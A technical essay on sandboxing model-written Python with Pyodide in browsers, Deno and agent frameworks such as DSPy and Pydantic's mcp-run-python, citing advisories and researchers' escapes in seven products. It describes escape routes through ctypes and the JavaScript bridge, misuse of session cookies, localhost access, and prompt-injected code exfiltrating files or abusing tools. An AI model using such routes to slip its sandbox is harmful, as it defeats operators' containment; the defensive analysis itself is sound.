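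Untrusted code can also get around a blocked function by using a feature that seems harmless. pysandbox blocked the usual ways of opening files, but Python's error reports quote lines of source code, and untrusted code could use them to read other files. To rule out such cases, a developer would have to review the whole interpreter, and Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in just two directories of Python 3.4's source. pysandbox's protections made it hard to use, because they blocked basic operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary.

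Stinner concluded that a secure sandbox has to enclose the entire Python process. Pyodide encloses the interpreter in WebAssembly, but the bridge and ctypes provide ways out. If an application relies on a list of names to block them, it has the same problem as pysandbox, because the list is enforced inside the interpreter it is meant to control.

In *Challenge*, a 2016 thread on Python's developer mailing list, a participant defended a newer Python sandbox by arguing that all security software has flaws. Apple and the Linux kernel developers also fix flaws as people find them, the participant said, so it was unfair to expect more of one Python programmer. No sandbox is perfect, but an operating system checks permissions when a process makes a system call, so its developers know where the checks belong. A list of forbidden Python names has no such checkpoint, and closing one way around the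 list gives little information about how many remain.

### Four places to enforce a restriction

An operator can restrict Python code through forbidden names, allowed names, the contents of the build or the permissions of the host process.

| Restriction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden names | Block js and ctypes | Code may get the same function by another route |
| Allowed names | Permit only pandas and a few standard modules | Permitted modules refer to others |
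| A smaller build | Leave out ctypes and unneeded Emscripten functions | The bridge remains, and the operator has to maintain the build |
| Limits on the host process | Give the JavaScript runtime no files, network or credentials | Code can misuse anything the host still needs |

An allowlist of names has a safer default than a blocklist, because a powerful module added in a new version of Python stays blocked until someone permits it. The restriction still depends on names, though, and useful packages bring in others, as Pigment's engineers found with pandas. Choosing the contents of jsglobals also creates an allowlist, but ctypes bypasses it.

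Removing a function from the build is more reliable, because a script cannot call code that does not exist, whatever references it finds. Emscripten can strip parts of its JavaScript runtime that a program does not appear to use, although it does this to reduce file size. A contributor to the forum thread *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* proposed embedding a less capable Python runtime, so that a script that reached the runtime through introspection would not automatically break out. A Pyodide operator would have to make a custom build for each release, and packages that need ctypes would stop working. Removing the bridge as well would break packages that use it for input and output, such as the web library httpx and the charting library matplotlib.

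PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, took this approach much further. Its sandboxed build replaced every call to an outside function with a request to a separate controlling process. When a script tried to open a file, the interpreter sent the name of the operation and the file's path to the controller, then waited for a reply. The controller could deny the request or supply a file from a virtual directory. According to PyPy, even an attacker who controlled the interpreter could only send requests and read replies. PyPy no longer maintains this build, but Monty works similarly. Its interpreter cannot open a file itself, so it pauses and sends the host a description of the operation.

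Limits on the host process are the most dependable choice for an application that needs the ordinary version of Pyodide. They apply even if a script gains full control of the JavaScript, so the operator need not predict how it might do so. But they are only useful if they are strict. One of the products that Tokarev and Pearl tested allowed Deno to start other programs so that an agent could run its tools. A script that got from Pyodide into Deno could start programs too.

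In the shop example, suppose `get_price` queries a password-protected database. If the function connects to the database from the same JavaScript runtime as Pyodide, a hostile script may be able to read the password. A safer design keeps the connection in a separate process, which accepts a product code and returns a price. `get_price` then returns a promise, so the model has to write `await get_price("A1")`. If the runtime has no other access or private data, a script that takes control of it can do little more than ask for prices, which it could already do.

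Name restrictions are still worth using inside such a limit. Most model-written code is not hostile, and a model may import js simply because other Pyodide programs do. An error message saying that the module is unavailable, and that prices come from shop, can help the model correct the program. Blocking ctypes also gives a hostile script fewer easy options. Tokarev and Pearl accept such restrictions as a useful short-term control if the operator also reduces the available functions and restricts the host. In *Challenge*, an earlier mailing-list discussion about pysandbox, Stinner (2010) quotes a message suggesting that Google's Python sandbox was mostly there to show programmers what they could and could not do, while the operating system provided the real security.

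## Pyodide in the browser: analysis features on the user's own machine

When a chat application runs Pyodide in the browser, the language model stays on a server and only the Python it writes runs on the user's machine. Suppose a personnel manager has a file of 1,200 salaries and asks which department has the highest median pay. The page sends the question and the file's column names to the model, which writes a short pandas script. Pyodide runs the script in the browser tab, where the script reads the file and prints the median for each department. The page sends the medians back so that the model can write its answer, and the individual salaries never leave the tab.

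The salaries stay on the user's machine only if the script prints nothing else. Model-written scripts often start by printing the data, and `print(df)` on a table this long shows the first five and last five rows, so the page would send ten people's salaries to the server. Error messages can also quote values from the file. An application that promises to keep data local has to control what the page sends to the server, for example by limiting the length of the output or showing it to the user first.

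In *ComputeGPT*, Lewis and Jiao (2023) made an early case for running model-written Python in the user's browser. Their system used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn a numerical question into Python, ran the code with Pyodide, and displayed both the code and the result. They argued that running such code on a server exposes the server to takeover, overload and data theft, and that running it in the browser limits the damage. They also claimed that browser execution reduces server load and latency and improves privacy, and they expected the user's hardware to be the only limit on a calculation.

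The ComputeGPT benchmark measured only correct answers, so it tested none of this. ComputeGPT got 98% right, compared with 48% for ChatGPT answering directly and 64% for GPT-4 through Bing. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 50 questions. The same code would presumably have given the same answers on a server, so the result supports running code in general, not running it in a browser.

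### The browser's process sandbox

Browsers are built to run untrusted code, since almost every web page contains programs the user has not inspected. A modern browser runs each page in an operating-system process with very few permissions. That process cannot open the user's files or start other programs itself. It must send such requests to a more privileged part of the browser, which applies rules such as requiring the user to choose the file. If hostile Python exploited a bug in the browser's WebAssembly engine, the attacker would control only the restricted process and would normally need a second flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

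Pyodide can crash Microsoft Edge when the user has turned on the browser's enhanced security mode, according to *Python Code Execution* in the documentation for Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations host themselves. One suggested fix is to turn the mode off, which also removes its protection on other websites.

The process sandbox does nothing for the user's account on the website, which a script inside the page could still misuse.

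### Origins, cookies and workers

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, such as https://chat.example.com. According to WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, browsers treat code from the same origin as mutually trusted and give it equal authority. Python running in a chat page cannot read the webmail that the user has open in another tab, because the webmail has a different origin. But if the Python runs on the chat application's own origin, the browser treats it like the application's own code.

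This matters most for the user's login. When someone signs in, the server usually gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to that server. Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7053*, a rebuttal of a report about cookie theft, describes the usual protections. The browser sends a cookie only to its own domain, and scripts cannot read a cookie that has the HttpOnly setting. These rules make the cookie hard to steal, but a script on the application's origin can use it without stealing it, because the browser adds the cookie when the script sends a request to the application. To the server, that request looks much like one the user made by clicking a button.

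Running Pyodide in a web worker keeps the page responsive but does not change this. *WebTigerPython* (Bachmann, Kohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python environment for Swiss schools that runs Pyodide in a worker to keep the page responsive. PyodideU, a similar tool, runs Python on the page's main thread and keeps interrupting it so that the page can respond. In the paper's test, a calculation that took WebTigerPython 0.38 seconds took PyodideU 107 seconds.

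Code in a worker cannot read or change what the page displays, which is one security benefit. This restriction also prevented Matplotlib from drawing charts directly on the page in WebTigerPython, so the team had it draw each chart in memory and pass the finished image to the main thread. However, a worker has the same origin as the page that started it, so Python inside it can still send requests with the user's cookie.

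### A worker that could act for the user

An early Open WebUI release note, reproduced in Cloudron's *OpenWebUI*, described its Pyodide feature as "running securely within a sandboxed browser environment". That fairly described the risk to the user's computer, but not to their account. Before version 0.10.0, Open WebUI ran Pyodide in a worker on the application's own origin. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59214* (2026) explains that Python in a shared chat could therefore make requests as whichever user ran it. If an administrator ran it, the code could add functions that run on the server. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

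Open WebUI ran the code in the browser instead of on the server, but the code could still reach the server through an administrator's account. The browser allows any script on that origin to make the requests this took, so neither WebAssembly nor the browser's process sandbox had failed. The attack in the advisory required a person to press Run. Open WebUI can also let the model run code by itself, and code altered by a prompt injection would presumably have had the same authority.

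The security page for panel-live, a tool for putting editable Python examples in web pages, claims that Pyodide code cannot make requests to the hosting server's internal interfaces. That may well be true for a public documentation site with no user accounts, where a script can get only what any visitor can. On a site with logins, it is true only if the developer prevents such requests.

### Moving the code to another origin

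Open WebUI's repair was to run Pyodide in a sandboxed frame. A frame is a web page embedded in another page, and its `sandbox` attribute removes most of its privileges. The outer page can then return individual privileges by name:

```html
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts" src="/python-runner.html"></iframe>
```

This frame can run scripts but lacks the `allow-same-origin` permission, so the browser gives it an opaque origin, which matches no other origin, even that of the site that supplied the frame. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3590* (2026), requests from the frame to Open WebUI no longer carry the session cookie, and the browser blocks the responses. Pyodide's `js` module still works but gives Python access only to the frame's own window.

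The outer page sends the script to the frame as a message and receives the output the same way. It has to treat that output as untrusted. If it inserted the output into the page as HTML, for example, any script in the output could run on the application's origin.

Granting both permissions can cancel the protection. Open WebUI granted both in a separate feature that previewed HTML files, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026). The preview used a sandboxed frame, but a script in the file ran with the application's full authority. OSV lists the severity as 8.2. If a product is described as using a "sandboxed frame", developers should check which permissions the frame has.

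A frame with an opaque origin has no lasting storage, so the user's files disappear when the page reloads. Open WebUI has a setting that keeps them, but it runs the worker on the application's origin again, which brings back the risk of doing so.

A separate web address avoids that choice. LiveCodes, an online code editor, serves its application from livecodes.io and runs users' code at sandbox.livecodes.io on a different port. A frame with its own real origin can have its own storage. But browsers treat subdomains of one domain as the same site for some cookie rules, so a request from a sandbox subdomain may still carry the main application's cookie, even though the script cannot read the reply. A separate domain with no logins of its own is safer.

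| Where Pyodide runs | Can it read or change the application's page? | Can it use the user's login? | Can it keep files after a reload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thread of the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker on the application's origin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxed frame with an opaque origin | No | No | No |
| Frame on a separate domain | No | Not with suitable cookie settings | Yes |

### Restricting the network

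In all four arrangements, Python can still contact other websites. The repaired version of Open WebUI allows this and also copies files attached to the chat into Pyodide's file system, so a program altered by prompt injection could send an attached file to an attacker. The browser's cross-origin rules do not prevent this, because the attacker can configure the receiving server to accept the request.

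The application can set its own limits with a content security policy, a list of rules that a web server sends with a page and the browser enforces. The rule `connect-src` lists the addresses that scripts may contact, but it does not cover image requests, which can also carry data in their addresses. A safer policy starts with `default-src 'none'`, which blocks scripts, images, connections and most other content. The developer then permits only the file server that supplies Pyodide and its packages, and allows the page to compile WebAssembly.

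If a worker has its own web address, the policy must also be sent with the worker's script, because the worker doesn't follow the policy of the page that started it. Code in a frame can also try to send out private data by putting it in a web address and loading that address in the frame, so the outer page needs a rule limiting which addresses its frames may load.

With such a policy, a script cannot look up today's exchange rates or install a package from PyPI. The application can often fetch what the script needs before running it. If a user asks for sales in euros, the page can download the rates from an approved source and copy them into Pyodide's file system, much as Pigment's trusted service fetched rows for its server sandbox.

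### What ChatGPT and Claude have used

Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it’s complicated*, found that the Run button in ChatGPT's canvas, an editing panel beside the conversation, ran Python in the browser using Pyodide. At the time, the code could fetch data from any website that permitted cross-origin requests, but it could not read files that the user had uploaded to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's older Code Interpreter ran in a container on OpenAI's servers, where it could read uploaded files but had no network access.

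This division kept uploaded files away from code that could use the network, but it did not protect the conversation. A model can copy anything it has read into the program it writes, and Willison suggested that a prompt injection could leak private information this way. Before running the code, ChatGPT warned users that the code could make network requests and asked them to review it. Few people can review code reliably, and users who cannot write code may not be able to review it at all.

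OpenAI later added firmer controls. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* states that Python in canvas runs in the browser and that network access for canvas code is off by default on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, which prevents users from approving network access for canvas code. OpenAI acknowledges that this setting does not stop prompt injection. It limits the outgoing requests an attacker would need to collect the data, so it does not depend on the user or the model noticing the attack.

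OpenAI is phasing out Canvas. It removed Canvas from the GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but kept it for a limited time for paying users of older models. ChatGPT now puts code in blocks within the conversation, some of which have a Run button for Python. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* describes a sandbox and administrator controls over network access, but does not specify whether the Python runs in the browser or on a server. The new feature therefore may not use Pyodide.

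Claude's analysis features have not used Pyodide. Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* describes a tool that ran JavaScript, and Willison notes that it ran in the user's own browser. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it was replacing this tool with code execution, which can also produce spreadsheets and reports for download. Code execution runs Python in a container on Anthropic's servers. On the consumer plans, the container can download packages from approved sources by default, according to *Create and edit files with Claude*. Organisations can turn network access off, but connections to outside tools through MCP still work.

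### Open WebUI and browser notebooks

Open WebUI still uses Pyodide by default, both for its Run button and for code that the model runs by itself. The model can use pandas, scikit-learn and a short list of other packages, including libraries for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but cannot install more. Administrators can block imports of particular modules, though Open WebUI describes this as a convenience and "not a security boundary".

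Open WebUI now calls its Pyodide engine "legacy" and may deprecate it in a future release. For larger jobs it recommends Open Terminal, which supports all Python packages and shell commands. Anthropic also presented its server container as more powerful than the browser tool it replaced. Both explanations are about what the code can do, so the move away from the browser is not evidence that a well-isolated browser sandbox is unsafe.

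The EuroPython abstract mentions that the notebooks JupyterLite and marimo also run on Pyodide. In these general programming tools, a person may write the code or paste it from a model. JupyterLite usually saves the user's work in IndexedDB, a browser database. JupyterLite's *Configure the browser storage* warns that the application generally fails to start properly if browser security settings prevent it from storing data. A developer who wanted to run model-written code in JupyterLite inside an opaque-origin frame would probably have to enable its memory-only storage, and users would lose their work when they reloaded the page.

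### Security and privacy in practice

Lewis and Jiao's security claim is strongest for the service and its other customers. An endless loop uses the processor of the person who asked for it, and two customers' programs run on different machines. Code that runs on a server can put the service at risk. Open WebUI's server-side alternative uses the notebook software Jupyter, and a flaw in versions before 0.8.12 let users run code there after an administrator had disabled code execution. According to OSV's *GHSA-482j-2pq6-q5w4*, such code could read the container's files and contact every internal service on the same Docker network.

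Browser code can't connect directly to the operator's internal services, but it runs on the user's network. In an office, it may be able to send requests to internal company addresses, although the browser usually prevents it from reading the replies. This is another reason to set a network policy even when the sandbox has no access to the user's login.

The privacy claim depends on what the application sends to a server. ComputeGPT still sent users' questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's servers, so only the calculation was local. In Open WebUI, a file attached to a message goes to the server, and the browser then downloads a copy for Pyodide. The server also stores the charts that a script prints into the chat. Users can instead load a file directly into the browser through the Files tab, but someone who attaches a spreadsheet to a message gains little privacy from running the analysis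 locally. This may not matter much for a self-hosted service, because the server belongs to the user's own organisation.

### Cost and control

Running code in the browser reduces the server's work. Bachmann and colleagues avoided running students' programs on a server partly because of the high cost. Their WebTigerPython had about 500 users a day and needed no accounts. It could store a short program in the web address that students shared, which avoided the cost of a database. A chat application saves less, because the model still needs a server. ComputeGPT as a whole therefore still needs server-side processing, contrary to Lewis and Jiao's claim that browser execution removes that need. They give no figures for the saving.

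The ComputeGPT paper's claim about latency is also uncertain. ComputeGPT could show a result as soon as Pyodide had calculated it, without contacting a server again. But an agent that needs the result to plan its next step has to send it back to the model, and every new user has to download the interpreter first. Pyodide also limits calculations to 4 GB of memory, even when the user's machine has far more.

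The service gets these savings by giving up control of the machine that produces the answer. A user can open the browser's developer tools and change the script, the data or the result. The personnel manager has no reason to do this when analysing her own file, but a student whose homework program runs in the browser may want to fake a passing result. The server therefore has to rerun the tests before it records a grade, though the page can run them first for quick feedback.

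When the page sends a script's output to the model, the application should give that output no more authority than a message the user typed, because it comes from the user's machine. If the output lists the user as an administrator, the server still has to verify it. Work that must finish unsupervised, such as a weekly report due on Monday morning, needs a server because closing the browser tab ends the program.

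## Pyodide under Deno: Pydantic's MCP server and DSPy

An agent that runs on a server or from the command line has no browser to contain Pyodide, so its developer has to choose another JavaScript runtime. Under Node.js, a script that uses Pyodide's bridge to reach JavaScript has all the permissions of the user's account. Deno limits the script to what the developer permitted at start-up, even if it takes control of the surrounding JavaScript. Grist moved Pyodide from Node.js to Deno after its 2026 flaw.

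Deno is also easy to add to an application. A Python program can start it as a child process, send it code, read the result and kill it if it runs for too long. Willison's *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno* describes an early version of this arrangement. Willison's *28 posts tagged “deno”* mentions a similar design at Val Town, which runs its users' JavaScript by starting Deno processes from a Node.js application and terminating any that take too long.

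### Deno's permission flags

A program that Deno starts without flags cannot read or write arbitrary files, use the network, read environment variables or start other programs. The developer lifts these restrictions on the command line:

```
deno run --allow-read=./data --allow-net=example.com main.ts
```

With this command, main.ts can read files in the data folder and contact example.com. If it tries to open a file elsewhere, Deno raises an error. A flag without a value grants the whole category, so `--allow-read` alone lets the program read every file the user's account can read.

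| Flag | Example of a narrow grant | What an unlimited grant gives away |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | One data folder | Private documents, keys and saved passwords |
| `--allow-write` | One output folder | The ability to overwrite files, including programs that will run later |
| `--allow-net` | example.com on port 443 | A way to send data out, and access to services on the internal network and the machine itself |
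| `--allow-env` | One variable | All environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and keys |
| `--allow-sys` | The operating system's version | Details such as the user name, host name and network interfaces |
| `--allow-run` | The program git | Anything the user's account can do |
| `--allow-ffi` | One native library | Anything the user's account can do |

Deno cannot contain a program that sandboxed code starts under `--allow-run`, because the new program runs separately with its own permissions. It also cannot contain a native library loaded under `--allow-ffi`, because the library can make system calls directly. Deno's *Security and permissions* advises developers to treat both flags as equivalent to `--allow-all`, which turns the sandbox off. Limiting `--allow-run` to one named program helps only if that program is harmless. For instance, code that is allowed to start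 Deno itself can start a second copy with no restrictions.

A narrow permission can also cover more than the developer expects. When a program opens a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), Deno checks the location of the link rather than its target. If the data folder contains a link to a document elsewhere on the disk, the program can usually read that document too. Links to certain sensitive system folders need further permission.

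Deno gives all code on the same thread the same permissions, including Pyodide and the code that starts it. If the start-up code needs permission to read Pyodide's files or download packages, the model's script gets that permission too. A developer can avoid this by having the start-up code give up the permission before it runs the script. Deno can also run part of a program in a web worker with fewer permissions, but Pyodide and the Python script inside that worker would still share them.

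When a program started from a terminal needs a permission it lacks, Deno may pause and prompt the user to grant it. The user could approve the request without realising that it came from a model's script. With the `--no-prompt` flag, the request fails instead.

Deno allows some access without any flag. It loads the modules named in a program's import statements without checking file or network permissions, and by default it accepts imports from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and from seven other hosts. Its documentation is unclear about whether a program can also import code from those hosts using an address computed at run time. Developers can prevent this with `--cached-only`, which stops Deno from downloading more code. Deno also lets separate runs of the same application share data through features such as local storage, even without write permission. A hostile script may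 therefore be able to leave data for the next run or fill up the disk, so an operator who wants every run to start clean needs to delete this storage too.

Deno can record every access in a log file, allowed or denied, which helps operators find the smallest workable set of permissions. It can also send every permission check to a separate program that applies the operator's own rules. In that case, Deno ignores its command-line permission flags and shuts down if it loses contact with the program.

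### From a tool call to a result

Pydantic's mcp-run-python was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to language-model applications, and it gave agents a Python tool built on Pyodide and Deno. When Willison wrote about it on 18 April 2025, an application started it with a Deno command that granted network access and allowed reading and writing only in a folder called node_modules. In `stdio` mode, the server exchanged messages with the application through standard input and output, so it didn't need a network port. Pydantic also provided an HTTP version that could run on another machine.

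Pydantic's own example asks how many days there are between 1 January 2000 and 18 March 2025. The application gives the model the question and a description of the server's tool, run_python_code. In the log that Willison published, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with a call to that tool containing this program:

```python
from datetime import date

date1 = date(2000, 1, 1)
date2 = date(2025, 3, 18)

days_between = (date2 - date1).days
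print(f"Number of days between {date1} and {date2}: {days_between}")
```

The application passes the program to the Deno process, where the server runs it with Pyodide. Python subtracts the dates and prints 9208. The server collects the printed text, any error messages and the value of the final expression, and returns them to the application. The application adds them to the model's input, and the model's reply to the user gives the answer as 9,208 days.

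Willison also ran the example with Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller model, on a personal computer. That model used the tool only after Willison told it to. A model with access to a sandbox may still guess the answer instead of running code.

### Installing packages before running the code

The April 2025 command gave the model's program more access than a date calculation needs. The program could contact any address and change the files in node_modules, where the server kept its installed packages. A hostile program could have altered a package that later runs would load.

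Pydantic later divided the work between two Deno processes. The first has write access to node_modules and installs the packages that the developer has requested. The second has only read access to the folder, and runs the model's code. For a program that uses NumPy, the developer can start the server like this:

```
uvx mcp-run-python --deps numpy stdio
```

The first process installs NumPy and finishes before the model's program starts. The program can then import NumPy but can't use Deno's file permissions to replace it for the next session. However, the developer has to list the packages when starting the server. If a later program in the conversation needs another package, the application has to start a new server.

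Read-only access protects the files on disk, but not the JavaScript running in memory. Pydantic's helper function, code_sandbox, lets a developer run several programs one after another in a single sandbox. One program can therefore change how the server handles the next without writing any file.

### The advisories and the project's retirement

The GitHub Advisory Database published two advisories about mcp-run-python on 9 February 2026. *MCP Run Python has a Sandbox Escape & Server Takeover Vulnerability* reports that nothing separated Python from the surrounding JavaScript, so a program could take control of the server and replace its tools. *MCP Run Python Deno Sandbox Misconfiguration Allows SSRF Attacks via Localhost Access* reports that the network permission included the host machine, so a program could contact local services that outsiders could not reach. Both advisories cover every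 version up to the last, 0.0.22, and rate the severity 5.8 out of 10.

A developer could close the network hole by narrowing or removing one flag in the source code. Separating Python from JavaScript is much harder, because the server and Pyodide ran in the same process and every Deno permission applied to both. For that flaw, GitHub recommends disabling the bridge or moving execution to a separate sandbox such as a container.

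Pydantic made no repair because it had already archived the project on 30 January 2026. In the notice reproduced by Glama, it gave the reason as "no safe way to run Python within pyodide safely with reasonable latency". Besides the risks to files and later programs, Pydantic objected that a script could use up all the machine's memory and that Deno had no good way to prevent this. The company now recommends its own interpreter, Monty.

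The mention of latency explains why Pydantic did not start a new Deno process for every program. A new process would stop one program from altering the next, but Pydantic's *Monty* reports that a fresh Pyodide sandbox in Deno takes 2.7 seconds to start. For a date calculation that takes a few milliseconds, nearly all the waiting would be for startup.

### DSPy and recursive language models

DSPy, a Python framework for building language-model applications, still uses Pyodide and Deno. It began at Stanford, and DSPy's *Program, don’t prompt, your LLMs* lists Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among its production users. Its recursive language model (RLM) feature depends heavily on running model-written code and takes its approach from *Recursive Language Models* by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025).

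Language models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer. In a recursive language model, the text stays in a Python variable instead of in the prompt. The model starts with only the variable's name, type and length and a short preview of the text, and it writes programs to explore the rest.

Suppose a user supplies a report of 500,000 characters and asks for the company's total revenue. In DSPy's worked example, the model first prints the opening 2,000 characters. It then writes a search for sentences that mention revenue and a dollar amount, which finds two: "Revenue in Q4: $5,000,000" and "Total revenue: $20,000,000". Next it passes the second sentence to another language model by calling a function named llm_query:

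```python
result = llm_query(f"Extract the total revenue from: {matches[1]}")
print(result)
```

This prints $20,000,000, and the model calls SUBMIT to return that figure as its answer. The call to llm_query is the recursive part, because the model's program calls a model. Such a simple sentence doesn't really need this call, but it helps when a program has found many passages that need interpretation. The developer can use a cheaper model for these calls.

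By default, DSPy allows 20 rounds of code and 50 calls to the second model. It shows the main model at most 10,000 characters of output from each round, so printing the whole report by mistake doesn't fill the model's input. If the main model uses all 20 rounds without submitting an answer, DSPy asks it to produce one from the record of what it has done.

According to its documentation, DSPy's *RLM* executes this code by default in PythonInterpreter, which runs Pyodide in Deno. Developers can replace PythonInterpreter with another interpreter, such as a remote sandbox. RLM is still marked as experimental. The current release as of November 2026, DSPy 3.4.1, is advertised as improving PythonInterpreter.

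### What DSPy's interpreter can access

Without any special settings, DSPy starts Deno with a command equivalent to this, apart from some internal arguments:

```
deno run --no-config --no-lock --node-modules-dir=false \
  --allow-read=RUNNER,DENO_CACHE RUNNER
```

RUNNER stands for the path of DSPy's JavaScript start-up file, and DENO_CACHE for the folder where Deno keeps downloaded packages, including Pyodide. The command grants no permission to write files, use the network, access environment variables or start processes. Pyodide has to read its own files from the cache, but the start-up file drops that access once Pyodide has loaded. A script that reaches Deno through the bridge can therefore read very little.

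DSPy adopted these settings after a security mistake. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-12695* (2025) describes an overly permissive sandbox configuration that let attackers steal sensitive files from applications that passed user input to an agent with PythonInterpreter. PyPA Advisory Database's *DSPy does not properly restrict file reads* (2026) lists all versions up to 3.0.3 as affected. According to its release notes, DSPy 3.1.1, which introduced RLM, removed the broad read permission. Willison had warned in the early Deno experiment that a bare read flag exposed every file, and had limited the flag to the start-up script and Pyodide's folder.

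A developer can give the interpreter access to particular files, network hosts or environment variables. DSPy copies permitted files into Pyodide's file system and, by default, copies any changes to writable files back to the originals after the script runs. A buggy script can therefore damage the user's only copy of a spreadsheet. Developers can prevent this by granting read access only, or by turning off copying back and checking the results before updating the originals. DSPy rejects any write permission that overlaps its start-up file or Deno's cache, so a script can't alter the code the next interpreter loads.

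Developers can also supply their own command for starting Deno, for example to run it in a container. The custom command replaces DSPy's flags instead of adding to them. A developer who uses `deno run -A` to get past an error turns off the sandbox, even though the code still runs in Pyodide.

### Fixed versions of Pyodide and Deno

DSPy specifies which version of Pyodide to use, but Deno normally looks for configuration files in the current folder and the folders above it. If an agent is working in a repository that someone else wrote, a package.json file there could make Deno load a different package instead of Pyodide, and that package would run as JavaScript with all the sandbox's permissions. DSPy now makes Deno ignore these files. Its earlier documentation told users to set an environment variable to do this, which they could easily forget.

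The command `pip install "dspy[deno]"` installs Deno as a Python package, which adds 40 to 50 MiB. A team that pins its Python packages can then pin Deno the same way, so the application behaves the same on every machine, but the team still has to update the pinned version to get security fixes.

### How long an interpreter lasts

RLM creates a new interpreter for each question, uses it for every round and then shuts it down. In the revenue example, the list of matching sentences is still in memory when the next program reads the second one. Another question from the user runs in a separate Deno process, without the earlier variables. DSPy doesn't restart a session that has stopped, because it can't reconstruct the Python variables.

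This also makes the slow start easier to accept. If Pyodide takes 2.7 seconds to start and the model uses all 20 rounds, startup adds an average of 0.135 seconds per round, which is probably much less than the model takes to write each program. An application that starts an interpreter for one short calculation still has to wait the full 2.7 seconds.

Developers can keep an interpreter open and pass it to RLM themselves. DSPy supports this only for successive calls to the same RLM object, because variables and tools from one call remain available in the next. Deno's flags do not separate users who share an interpreter, so a web service needs a separate interpreter for each user.

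### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The function llm_query needs network access and usually an API key, but the sandbox has neither. When a script calls it, the Deno process sends the application a message with the function's name and arguments. The application calls the second model and sends back the answer. The key stays in the application's process, which the script can't read even if it takes control of the Deno process.

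Developers can add their own tools in the same way. DSPy's documentation gives the example of fetch_metadata, which uses a document's identifier to look up its details in a database. The function runs with the application's full permissions, so it has to check which documents the current user may see. If the long report contains a planted instruction, the model could write a program that requests details of every document in the database. Deno would not block those requests, because the script is only sending messages the application has agreed to accept.

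The limit of 50 model calls is more reliable, because the application counts the calls. A call that sends three questions at once counts as three. When the script exceeds the limit, it gets an error, and the model can change its approach, for example by combining results in Python instead of asking another model. DSPy also ends the session if it receives a badly formed reply or one that doesn't match its request. These checks don't verify that a correctly formed answer is true, so an injected program could submit $5,000,000 as the total revenue without breaking any rule.

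### Telling the model about its environment

PythonInterpreter has a text, execution_instructions, that describes the lasting limits of Pyodide. RLM puts this text in the model's instructions before the first round, so the model is less likely to waste its 20 rounds on features that Pyodide lacks. The application can read the text without starting Deno, so it doesn't have to wait for Pyodide before sending the first request to the model.

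The text is tied to the interpreter because another sandbox may have different limits. A developer who replaces PythonInterpreter with a remote container can supply a new description. Without one, the model gets only general instructions. DSPy also gives reminders while the code is running. If a program calculates something but prints nothing, the model gets a message that it may have forgotten to print.

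### Which of Pydantic's objections remain

DSPy's permissions largely resolve the objection about files and also avoid the local-network flaw in mcp-run-python. By default, a script that controls Deno has no network access and almost no files to steal. Each permission a developer adds weakens this protection. For instance, a script allowed to contact example.com can send that site anything it has read.

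The flags do not prevent a script from altering the JavaScript runtime. DSPy limits the damage by discarding the process at the end of each run, but a program injected in one round can still change how the next round's program behaves. This matters more when a run combines a public web page with a private contract, because a program planted through the page can read the contract and misuse any tool that sends messages or changes records. It may not matter when all the text in the run comes from one source, since a hostile document could mislead the model anyway.

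Pydantic's objection about memory also remains, because PythonInterpreter has no setting for maximum memory. It has no setting for maximum running time either, and the limits on rounds and model calls don't stop a single program from looping forever. An operator has to impose memory and time limits from outside, for example by running the Deno process in a container with a memory cap and killing it after a fixed time. Deno's developers recommend more than one layer of protection for untrusted code, including operating-system restrictions and a virtual machine or similar sandbox. Deno enforces its permissions inside its own process, so without these layers, a flaw in Deno could give a script everything the user's account can access.

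DSPy's default settings may well be enough for a tool that analyses the user's own files on a laptop, if losing the process or waiting for it to start is only an inconvenience. A public service that accepts programs from strangers also needs the outer container. Because the service must then maintain a container anyway, Pyodide's main remaining benefit is a second barrier.

Deno's future is also uncertain. Willison reported on 9 October 2026 that Cloudflare was acquiring Deno, and that the team would provide bug fixes and security updates for only one more year. Deno remains open source, so others may maintain it, but DSPy and similar projects will need a maintained runtime after that year. Node.js now has a permission system, which Willison notes can turn the network on or off but cannot allow only certain hosts. That would be enough for DSPy's default of no network access, but not for a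 developer who wants to allow a single site.

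## Products that relied on Pyodide as a security boundary

Tokarev and Pearl, researchers at the security company Cyera, found a way out of Pyodide in seven products and presented their results in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The products serve different purposes, and their maintainers responded differently. The severity scores in the table use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

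| Product and purpose | Pyodide's host | Severity | What an escape could reach | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n: automates work between online services | Node.js | 9.9 | Credentials for connected services | Moved Python to a separate runner |
| Grist: a spreadsheet with Python formulas | Node.js | 9.1 | Documents and credentials on the server | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium: a sandbox for code from users or models | Node.js in a container | 9.3 for each of two flaws | Everything in the container, and services on its network | Repaired one flaw, then archived the project |
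| smolagents: a framework for building agents | Deno | 8.3 | Other programs on the host | Removed the Pyodide option |
| langchain-sandbox: a sandbox for agents | Deno | None | System functions; effect on the host unclear | Archived the project |
| stlite: runs Python data applications without a server | Browser or Electron, optionally Node.js | None | Files of the person running a desktop application | Left isolation to the deployer |
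| cibuildwheel: builds and tests Python packages | Node.js | None | Publishing credentials and unreleased packages | Left isolation to the deployer |

After their first two discoveries, Tokarev and Pearl searched public code for other uses of Pyodide and checked whether Python could still load ctypes. They found more candidates than they tested, and the products were not a random sample, so seven failures out of seven do not give a failure rate for products that use Pyodide.

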